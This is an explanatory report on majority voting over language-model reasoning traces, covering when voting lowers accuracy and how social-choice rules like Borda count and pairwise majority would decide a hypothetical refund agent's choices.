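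*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* provides a test with newer models that includes the questions the vote gets wrong. Its early-stopping method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 79.71% for drawing 256 traces for every question, and used 17.6% as much compute.

### Votes over long answers

Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but for other answers the winner can depend on the rule. Suppose the refund agent's approvals consist of full refunds (0.22) and refunds minus postage (0.18). Approval wins with 0.40 if the software counts them together, but refusal wins with 0.35 if it counts them separately.

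Majority voting is little use for free-form text such as letters to a customer, because two letters will almost never match word for word and each would get one vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) instead puts all the responses into a new prompt and prompts the model to select the most consistent one. This works for any kind of text, but it replaces the count with another judgement by the model, so nothing guarantees that the result converges to the modal answer.

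*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes a method that keeps the individual facts that recur across a model's responses and merges them into one answer. In the paper's tests, this did better than picking a single response. The model might never have produced the merged text in a single run.

### What developers say about their products

Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers were experimenting with sampling several independent thought processes and selecting the best. Anthropic listed majority voting as one way to select, along with using a second model or a learned scoring function. The passage is about research and doesn't establish that Claude uses majority voting when it answers customers.

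Developers have also reported benchmark scores obtained by voting. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, Grok 3 beta scored 84.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% with parallel thinking. A customer who runs the model once shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Google sells a Gemini mode called Deep Think that reasons in parallel. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that it generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Jack Rae of Google DeepMind, quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), also described parallel chains of thought that can "integrate with each other". Traces in a self-consistency vote cannot influence one another, but the chains Rae describes can, so the mathematics of independent votes does not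 apply to a system that works as he describes.

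## When does majority voting make decisions worse?

Majority voting lowers accuracy on any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, even though the runs are independent. On a mixed set of questions, voting raises accuracy on some and lowers it on others, so the average can hide the losses. The average can also fall as the number of votes increases.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

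Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no set are easy and half are hard. A single run is right 80% of the time on the easy questions and 40% of the time on the hard ones.

| Number of votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 25 | over 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

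Two extra votes can change the result only if the leader is ahead by a single vote. Such close results soon become rare on the easy questions, but they remain common for longer on the hard ones. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂ and the number of votes goes from K to K + 2, with K odd, the accuracy gained on the easy group divided by the accuracy lost on the hard group is

[(2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] · [p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂))]^((K+1)/2).

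In this example, the ratio is 2 when going from one vote to three, 1.33 from three to five, and 0.89 from five to seven. Average accuracy therefore peaks at five votes.

This calculation follows a derivation in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's experiments with GPT-3.5, accuracy on 500 fact-checking questions also rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. On one hard question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. The example's even split between easy and hard questions is realistic. In slides on the work, Chen classes 53% of a set of high-school physics questions as easy and 47% as hard.

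Chen and colleagues show that an operator can estimate the best number of votes from a small set of questions with known answers. But that number is best only on average. In the example, five votes already reduce accuracy on the hard questions from 40% to 32%.

### When most questions lose and the average gains

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions on which majority voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single answer with that of a 64-answer vote.

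| Model | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. For example, a test might have five questions. On three of them, the correct answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong answer is more likely. On the other two, the correct answer has a probability of 50% and is the most likely one. A single run is right 32% of the time on average. A vote over many runs is right on the last two questions and wrong on the first three, for an average of 40%.

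The count includes every loss regardless of size, so a drop from 5% to zero counts as much as one from 45% to zero. Some losses were large, though, with the largest on a single question reaching 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Llama's results are also weaker evidence, because guessing among the four options would score 25%.

Bahuguna then tested three possible warning signs that a vote should not be trusted, each of which needed little computation. One was how much the answers agreed. The rule drew eight answers, accepted the leader if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise held the full vote of 64. It matched the full vote's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points and used about 30% to 40% fewer answers. A rule of this design could hardly have been more accurate than the full vote, because it never falls back on a single answer, and an answer that wins at least six of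 eight votes will usually win the full vote too.

Accuracy at each level of agreement is better evidence. When at least 75% of Qwen's answers agreed, the leading answer was correct 52.5% of the time. At the same level of agreement, Llama's was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half of its answers agreed. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

Another candidate was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over the whole output of about 600 tokens, only one of which is the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

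The last candidate was the model's confidence at the answer token. Even answers that disagreed with the majority typically had odds of at least 780 million to one over the next-best option, which fits the earlier finding that a trace nearly determines the decision that follows it. Correct answers had somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones across different questions. But a vote has to choose among answers to a single question, and Bahuguna found no detectable difference in confidence there.

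### How much confidence agreement deserves

Agreement among answers predicts accuracy better for some models and tasks than for others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They asked each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Higher agreement always went with a more accurate majority, but the rank correlation ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

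The largest version of GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but did not benefit from that consistency. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them. In a separate comparison, prompting mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

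The course members wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more, and the two models were equally accurate. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain option positions.

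Agreement is a better sign of correctness in open-ended mathematics. Althoubi found that on MATH-500, a correct answer from a Qwen3 model had more agreement than a wrong one about 92% to 96% of the time. Multiple-choice questions limit any such signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an answer the model worked out. Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond. If it guesses at random whenever it can't solve a question, it can solve 18% of the questions, and more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

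### Where wrong consensus comes from

Most traces can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. If a wrong answer has an 80% probability on some question, about 80% of independent traces will give it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities a model's fixed preference for certain answers can explain. They took batches of answers to one question in which the majority was wrong. They used other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The share explained is the agreement in the simulated wrong votes divided by the agreement in the real ones.

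For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the share was close to 100% on both GPQA and AIME. For the GPT-4.1 models, using Ding's data, it was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder probably doesn't mean that GPT-4.1's answers influence one another. The batches in Ding's data came from people who used different prompts, and a prompt can change which answer the model prefers. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from batch to batch, the simulation produced more than enough agreement on AIME. They can't separate the model's effect from the collection method's, because all the open-weight answers came from a fixed prompt and all the GPT-4.1 answers came from the course.

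### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Reasoning reduces the number of wrong answers, but Althoubi found that it also makes the remaining wrong answers more likely to match. Half of the study's 74,944 answers came from two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning on or off. Comparing the same model in both modes rules out differences in size or training as explanations.

If a question receives n wrong answers, of which n_a are the particular answer a, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

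C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose two of eight traces are correct. If the six wrong answers all differ, C is 0 and the correct answer wins the vote. If four of the six are the same and the other two differ from them and from each other, C is 0.4 and the wrong answer with four votes wins.

Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five benchmarks, with a median increase of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. Since a reasoning model makes errors on fewer and probably harder questions, Althoubi repeated the test using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. C rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

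Even so, turning reasoning on doesn't make voting harmful overall. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the traces were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On those questions, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bahuguna had no explanation for the failure of agreement. Althoubi proposes error concentration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

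### Answers that never appear and answers that lose

A wrong vote can have three causes, and they call for different remedies.

| What happened | Would more votes help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer never appeared | Only if it is the modal answer | A new source of answers, such as a program or another model |
| The correct answer appeared, but a wrong one is more likely | No | A way to recognise the correct answer |
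| The correct answer is the most likely one, but lost by chance | Yes | A way to recognise the correct answer |

A correct answer is more likely to appear when more traces are sampled. An answer with a probability of 2% appears at least once in 28% of 16-trace samples and 73% of 64-trace samples, but it has almost no chance of winning the vote at either size. On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone is enough to make most correct answers appear. In Bahuguna's second set of samples from Qwen, all 64 answers were wrong on only 10 of the 198 questions. In Ma and Zhang's open-ended competition problems, by contrast, no trace gave the correct answer in more than half of the votes that chose a wrong one.

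Chance played a larger part in the experiments in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, on school and competition mathematics, each at full and reduced numerical precision. A vote counted as harmful if greedy decoding got the question right and a vote over five traces got it wrong. This happened on 3% to 10.5% of questions. Voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5%, and it raised overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, it lowered the reduced-precision Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 12.5% to 9.5%.

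In 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of them, the correct answer was among the five but lost. These weak pluralities differ sharply from the near-unanimous errors in Ding's data. Li and colleagues' stopping rule from the previous section would require the leading answer among five traces to be at least three votes ahead.

Yang and colleagues describe much of the harm as a failure of aggregation and conclude that more traces are not the obvious solution. But five traces are too few to show whether the model usually gets the question wrong or whether the correct answer was the most likely one and lost the vote by chance. More traces would help in the second case.

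### Giving some votes more weight

Weighting votes by confidence could let a correct minority answer win if correct traces tend to be more confident than wrong ones on the same question. If a model is merely less confident on hard questions, every vote on a hard question loses weight equally and the winner stays the same.

None of Althoubi's 280 weighted combinations reliably beat a plain vote. Only five looked significant even before statistical correction, when chance alone would produce about 14. The weighted and plain votes rarely differed, and when they did, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A signal can also reverse, as in the smaller Qwen3 model, where a high probability for the answer token was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off and of a wrong one with reasoning on.

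*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two weighting methods, CISC and Soft-SC, that use samples more efficiently. This doesn't contradict Althoubi's result, because a method can reach the same answer with fewer samples without being more accurate.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes a method that was more accurate than majority voting. The researchers sampled 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, then divided each question's answers into 16 groups of eight. Part of each group's weight goes to its own most common answer, and the rest goes to groups with similar reasoning. The more a group's answers agree, the more weight its own most common answer gets. This method was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

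But the majority vote in this comparison counted the 16 group winners instead of the 128 answers, and scored every tie as wrong. A group that split five to three therefore counted as much as a unanimous one. Sakai and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the weight that depends on agreement within each group. A plain count of all 128 answers would already use some of that information, so the advantage over an ordinary self-consistency vote may be smaller. Asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true did not help, because its ratings were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

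### Replacing the winner

An operator can also override the vote when other evidence supports a different answer. Ma and Zhang call an override a rescue if it corrects an error and a regression if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N, so it can stay the same even when there are many of both.

The method described earlier, which replaces an answer when at least six of eight model-written programs agree on a different one, caused no regressions. Lowering the threshold to five added 0.2 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases.

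When a second model supplied the answers, helpers more accurate than the original model rescued up to 9 cases per 100. Less accurate helpers caused more regressions than rescues at thresholds of five and six. No combination of two models clearly beat using the more accurate one alone, so an operator with access to a better model should probably just use that model. When the weakest model supplied the original vote, the combination scored lower than a simple vote over the stronger helper's eight answers.

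Another option is to vote only when the greedy answer looks uncertain. When Yang and colleagues tried this, it avoided 45% to 99% of the votes. They estimate that it kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, but they tested so few questions that the true figure could be below 90%.

### When one trace keeps repeating itself

Some methods save computation by interrupting a single trace at intervals, asking the model for its current answer, and stopping once several replies in a row agree. These replies all draw on the same reasoning, so an early mistake can affect every one of them. In a vote over separate traces, some traces might avoid that mistake.

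In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 stopping rules of this kind on two reasoning models and three mathematics benchmarks. They had set three combined standards for accuracy and savings in advance, and none of the rules met any of them. In one example, a model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

In a larger test on MATH-500, stopping at the first three matching replies without a hedging word such as "wait" gave the correct answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to the end. Waiting for 12 matching replies still saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine gave an answer that changed later in the full trace. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and 16 preserved a correct answer that would otherwise have been replaced by a wrong one.

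Many early replies seem to be placeholders that the model produces because the prompt requires an answer. When Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to ask for the answer at the same point in a trace, the replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Stopping early can still work with a signal other than agreement. DEER, which measures the model's confidence at natural breaks in its reasoning, lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy when it saved 28% of the tokens, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points for the same saving.

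### Larger models and decisions without an answer key

The highest rates of harm come from small models on hard questions. Bahuguna tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 1 billion and explicitly limit their claims to that range. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, which makes a wrong consensus more likely than on everyday questions.

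A more capable model is wrong less often, so voting can do harm on fewer questions. In Althoubi's data, switching on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced the share of GPQA questions with mostly wrong answers from 47.0% to 33.9%. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models through paid online services but could not get comparable results within the budget. No one has yet directly counted how often voting worsens the answers of the strongest models of late 2026.

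Consistent errors persist in larger models. In an exploratory check, Ding found similar overconfidence in three Claude models. Bahuguna cites a paper by Zhang and others (2026), who asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several equivalent wordings. The models were right about 90% of the time, but 60% of their errors had at least 80% agreement across the wordings. Confident errors therefore affected about 6% of the questions, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The tasks differ, and rewording a question isn't the same as sampling it again, so the two figures show only that such errors can become much rarer without disappearing.

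All these experiments rely on an answer key. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens on subjective tasks, and refund decisions have no answer key either. A vote over enough traces turns the refund agent's 40% chance of approval into near certainty, whether or not approval is right. Suppose a receipt has been altered and only the caution-first traces detect the change. A single run would refer the request to a human colleague 25% of the time, but a large vote would almost never do so.

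An operator can check for this by having experienced staff decide a sample of past requests, then comparing their decisions with those of single runs and of votes. The operator should compare them case by case, because an average can hide cases where voting does worse, and should give more weight to serious mistakes. This check works best when a decision depends on a fact, such as the date of purchase. When the traces agree on the facts and differ only on whether loyalty or policy should come first, the staff may disagree in the same way, and there may be no correct answer to compare the vote with.

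## Does majority voting aggregate preferences?

A self-consistency vote aggregates preferences only in a limited sense, because it counts the first choice in each reasoning trace and ignores the ranking of the other options. The traces are also samples from one model and have no interests to protect, so some of the usual arguments for majority rule don't apply. Other voting rules can produce a different decision from the same traces. Majority voting can also lead to refusing a refund even when each condition for granting it is met in most traces.

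### Finding an answer or settling a preference

A vote over traces estimates the correct answer to a mathematics problem. That answer doesn't depend on the vote, and an answer key can show whether the estimate is right. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) objects that majority voting can amplify errors, which makes sense only because there is a correct solution that the vote can miss.

A refund request may have no correct answer. Reasoning traces can all state that the item works, the customer is loyal and the deadline passed yesterday, but differ on whether loyalty or policy matters more. A majority vote then estimates only the decision the model makes most often. Like an election, it should be judged by whether it is a reasonable way to decide. Many requests combine a factual question, such as whether the item is faulty, with a judgment about how generous to be.

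### Voters without interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out three formal arguments for majority rule between two options. One is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to votes. The last condition means that extra votes for an option never hurt it and always break a tie in its favour.

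The theorem also holds for traces, but its conditions are less compelling. Fairness requires treating people alike, but treating traces alike makes sense only while there is no reason to trust one more than another. An operator who found such a reason could weight them unequally without wronging anyone. Treating the options alike may not even be desirable. The encyclopedia gives the presumption of innocence as a possible reason to favour one verdict, and a company could similarly require two thirds of the traces to agree before it declines a refund. On the night shift, when 60% of traces decline, a vote over many traces under that rule would almost always approve the refund.

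The jury theorem fits better, provided that there is a correct answer. It assumes that voters are independent and better than chance. According to the encyclopedia, Dietrich argues that nobody can have evidence for both assumptions at once. For example, sampled traces on one question are independent, but without knowing the answer we can't tell whether the model is usually right on it. We can measure its accuracy on many questions with known answers, but errors are correlated across such a set, as discussed earlier.

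The argument for giving every voter an equal say doesn't apply to traces, because a trace gains nothing when its answer wins. The argument depends on every voter gaining equally from getting their way, in which case majority rule satisfies the most voters and produces the greatest total benefit. Here the customer and the company have something at stake, but they don't vote. The number of traces on each side doesn't measure what each decision is worth to them, so that has to be estimated.

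Traces might still represent people indirectly. Chawla and colleagues, who found evidence of several orderings within single models, call a language model a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest that the model retains the different perspectives of the millions of people who wrote its training text and the many annotators who gave feedback. Even if it does, the share of traces that support a view doesn't follow the number of people who hold it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the refund agent's approvals from 40% to 46% without any change in people's views.

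A trace has no interests, so it has no reason to vote strategically, and in a separate run it has no information about the other votes. Voters in an election, by contrast, sometimes misreport their preferences to get a better result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that misreporting can benefit a voter under any rule that accepts all rankings, always picks one winner from three or more possible winners, and isn't a dictatorship.

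The customer does have a reason to influence the traces, and voting changes how much that influence affects the outcome. Suppose the agent can only approve or decline, and careful wording by the customer raises the share of traces that approve from 45% to 55%. The chance of approval rises by 10 percentage points with a single run, but from about 16% to 84% with a majority vote over 101 traces.

### Three winners from the same traces

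The refund agent's customer-first traces (0.40) rank approval first, then referral, then refusal. Its policy-first traces (0.35) have the reverse order, and its caution-first traces (0.25) put referral first, then refusal, then approval. We can apply four voting rules to these rankings:

- **Plurality** counts only first choices, as a self-consistency vote does.
- **Instant-runoff** removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those traces' next choice, until one option has a majority.
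- **The Borda count** gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.
- **Pairwise majority** compares the options two at a time and looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other.

| Rule | Approve | Refer | Decline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (share of first choices) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Approve |
| Instant-runoff (share in the final round) | 0.40 | out | 0.60 | Decline |
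| Borda count (average points) | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 | Refer |
| Pairwise majority (comparisons won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Refer |

In pairwise comparisons, referral beats approval by 0.60 to 0.40 and refusal by 0.65 to 0.35. Approval also loses to refusal, so plurality voting selects the option that loses to both of the others.

Referral does well in pairwise votes because it is a compromise. It is in the middle when the decisions are ordered from most to least generous, and no trace ranks it last. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majorities can't form a cycle if every voter has a favourite on such a line and, on each side of it, prefers closer options to more distant ones. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Here the middle voter is a caution-first trace, since 40% of traces are on the generous side and 35% on the strict side. The other 75% rank referral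 second, but plurality counts only first choices, and instant-runoff eliminates referral before counting those second choices.

Rankings can also reduce the number of traces needed to identify a winner. Plurality needs about 800 traces to put approval ahead of refusal 95% of the time, because their shares differ by only 0.05. The smaller of referral's pairwise leads is 0.20, so about 70 ranked traces identify it as the Condorcet winner with the same reliability.

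To use these rules, an operator must collect a full ranking from each trace or run a separate vote on each pair of options. The two methods can give different results, because the options presented can change the reasoning. Parts of a ranking may also have little reasoning behind them. For example, a trace that mostly makes the case for approval may contain almost no comparison of referral with refusal.

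None of the four rules accounts for how much better one option is than another. Suppose each trace also scores the decisions out of 10. Customer-first traces give approval 10, referral 1 and refusal 0. Policy-first traces give them 4, 5 and 6 respectively, and caution-first traces give them 4, 6 and 5. Approval now has the highest average, at 6.4, compared with 3.65 for referral and 3.35 for refusal. These averages are meaningful only if a score of 6 means the same thing in every trace, which is also the main concern about grading systems for elections discussed in the encyclopedia. Instructions that tie the scores to something concrete, such as expected cost, would help make them comparable.

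### One run as a random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. Each option therefore wins with a probability equal to its share of first choices, as *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains. A single run of the refund agent works the same way, drawing one trace at random and adopting its answer.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) compares averaging with random dictatorship as ways to combine the moral preferences of a majority group and a minority group. Averaging gives the minority less influence than its share of the population, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people exaggerate strategically, the majority can get its way entirely. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, gives the minority its way with a probability equal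 to its share and removes the incentive to exaggerate.

In 1,000 identical refund requests, single runs would produce about 400 approvals, 350 refusals and 250 referrals. Voting over enough runs for each request would produce nearly 1,000 approvals. Voting treats the customers alike, but it removes almost all the influence of policy and caution. Single runs preserve that influence only across many requests, since each customer receives one decision. Chawla and colleagues make a similar point about evaluations, which can report a stable average preference even though each user sees a single draw.

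Preserving minority views is valuable only if those views have merit. If the caution-first traces misread the date on the receipt, a quarter of the decisions made from single runs will contain that mistake.

A random dictatorship can also fail to pick good compromises. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* measures the loss by dividing the total utility of the best option by the expected total utility of the option the rule picks. In the worst cases, this ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. Suppose nine equal groups each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that group and nothing to anyone else, while a tenth option is worth 0.99 to everybody. A random dictatorship never picks the tenth option and yields an average utility of 0.11, so the ratio is about 9. Referral has a milder version of this problem, because most traces rank it second.

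The rule also ignores strength of preference, so a trace in which two options are rated almost equal has as much influence as one in which they are rated far apart. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) warns that a random dictatorship can carry out a majority's weak preferences while doing disproportionate harm to a minority.

### When similar answers split the vote

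In an earlier example, refusal won because the software counted full refunds (22%) and refunds minus postage (18%) separately. In elections, this is called vote splitting, where two similar candidates divide their supporters and a third wins.

Vote splitting is mainly a problem for plurality. Suppose the policy-first and caution-first traces rank both kinds of refund last and prefer the cheaper one, while the customer-first traces rank both above referral. Instant-runoff eliminates the refund minus postage first and transfers its 18% to the full refund, so the split doesn't change the outcome. Referral also still beats each kind of refund head to head, 60% to 40%.

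The Borda count has the opposite weakness, because adding a slightly worse copy of an option can help that option. Suppose the original menu also includes a fourth option, declining without an explanation, which every trace ranks just below an ordinary refusal. Ordinary refusal then gains one point in every trace and wins with an average of 1.95 points, against 1.90 for referral.

| Rule | Original menu | Approval split in two | Worse copy of refusal added |
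|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Approve | Decline | Approve |
| Instant-runoff | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Borda count | Refer | Refer | Decline |
| Pairwise majority | Refer | Refer | Refer |

Software can reduce splitting by merging equivalent answers before it counts them. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) describes a method that accounts for how similar the answers are in meaning. In tests on seven benchmarks with five open-weight models, it never did worse than self-consistency on average.

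Choosing which answers count as the same can determine which one wins the vote. Merging two wordings of the same fact is a technical matter, but merging two decisions can be a matter of policy. For example, a customer who cares little about postage may see a full refund and a refund minus postage as the same decision, while an accountant may see them as different.

### What voting does to consistency

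A large vote turns almost every choice probability into nearly 0 or nearly 1. When options are compared two at a time, this makes a fairly consistent chooser more consistent. Suppose no pair is tied and single runs satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so that whenever x beats y and y beats z in most runs, x also beats z in most runs. Large pairwise votes then pick the same winners, which form a ranking. Strong transitivity isn't necessary. The refund agent violates it, but large votes on its pairs consistently rank referral above refusal and refusal above approval.

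If weak transitivity fails, voting makes the inconsistency worse. Condorcet found this problem in elections, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even though every voter has a consistent ranking. The money-pump agent with three equally likely rankings is an example, since each preference in its cycle holds in 67% of runs. All three choices follow the cycle about 30% of the time with one run per pair, and more than 99% of the time with 101 votes per pair. With that many votes, a trader who charged a tiny fee for each swap around the cycle could expect the agent to accept nearly every one.

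With enough votes, majority voting can reveal even a very faint cycle. If each preference in the cycle holds in only 51% of runs, single choices form a cycle in one direction or the other about 25% of the time, as coin flips would. A majority vote over 10,001 traces per pair produces a cycle in the direction of the 51% preferences about 93% of the time.

On larger menus, plurality voting can create inconsistencies that single runs don't have. The refund agent has a fixed distribution over rankings, so a random utility model describes its single runs exactly, and they satisfy regularity. But in a large vote, adding referral to a menu of approval and refusal raises the probability of approval from nearly 0 to nearly 1. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can describe the outcomes of the vote.

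This can't happen to an agent that follows the Luce rule with fixed scores, because its highest-scoring option is the most likely choice on every menu. For other agents, whoever writes the menu may control the result. A manager who wants fewer approvals from the refund agent could remove the option to refer, without changing anything the agent has been told about refunds.

Changing the voting rule can't solve every problem of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

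- It accepts every combination of consistent rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking.
- It follows any unanimous strict preference.
- Its comparison of two options depends only on how the voters compare those two.
- It doesn't always follow one particular voter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem also applies to a single decision-maker who combines several criteria. The refund agent is more like this decision-maker than like an election, because its traces differ in whether the customer, the policy or the risk comes first.

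Arrow's theorem is less troubling for traces than for citizens, because some of its conditions are easier to give up. A rule that always follows the first trace is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, but it isn't unfair to the other traces, and an operator who runs the model once is already using it. If the trace ranks all the options consistently, the result is consistent, though it can vary between runs. An operator can also use pairwise majority when the options fall along a line such as generosity and the traces' preferences follow that line, as in the refund example.

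### Experiments with ranked answers

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether second and third choices help a model find correct answers. They prompted ten models to end each trace with a ranking of possible answers and sampled eight rankings per question. They combined the rankings using instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and a reciprocal-rank rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

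The questions came from six datasets. CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems) were multiple-choice. For WikiData (general knowledge), Date Understanding and Word Unscrambling, the model had to produce its own candidate answers.

On average across the datasets, all three rules beat a plain majority vote for every model. The table gives the plain vote's accuracy and the gain in percentage points for five of the models.

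| Model | Plain vote | Instant-runoff | Borda count | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.13% | +4.63 | +4.59 | +4.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.04% | +3.21 | +2.68 | +3.51 |
| Phi-3 7B | 71.35% | +1.49 | +0.86 | +1.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.36% | +4.94 | +4.85 | +5.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.93% | +0.48 | +0.16 | +0.37 |

Sakai and colleagues describe the gains from ranked voting as modest. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the ten models but now an old one, gained the least. The gains were also uneven across tasks, with about three quarters of GPT-3.5's gain under the reciprocal-rank rule coming from dates and scrambled words. Rankings made ties somewhat rarer, but with eight votes, only about 5% of CommonsenseQA questions had ties under the plain vote. Approval voting, which lets a voter support several options equally, performed much like the plain vote.

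Some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the voting rule, because the plain vote used traces that gave only one answer. To check this, the researchers took the top answer from a single ranked response. Asking for a ranking didn't reliably improve accuracy by itself, and it lowered accuracy on WikiData. But they ran this check with Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA and WikiData, where ranked voting had improved that model's accuracy by less than 1 point. On WikiData, the ranked methods also beat the plain vote when each response listed just one candidate. That advantage must come from the prompt or from chance, because there were no second choices to count.

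One of the paper's worked examples happens to contain a Condorcet cycle. Three responses rank the answers a-b-c, two rank them b-c-a and three rank them c-a-b, so a beats b by 6 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 3, and c beats a by 5 to 3. Instant-runoff picks c, but the Borda count would pick a, with 17 points to 16 for c and 15 for b on the paper's scale of three points for first place. The cycle is only a sign of mixed evidence if the question has a correct answer, but if the responses express preferences, it means that no option has majority support against all the others.

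Another method makes the comparisons after the traces are complete. *Joint Consistency*, an anonymous conference submission, uses a judge model to compare traces that reach different answers and estimate which is better. Under a simplifying assumption, the method selects the answer with the largest sum of pairwise win probabilities, as a Borda count does. In one example, four of six models gave the answer 2 to a counting problem, one gave 128 and one gave the correct answer, 254. A plain vote and a vote weighted by the judge's score for each trace both picked 2, but the pairwise comparisons picked 254.

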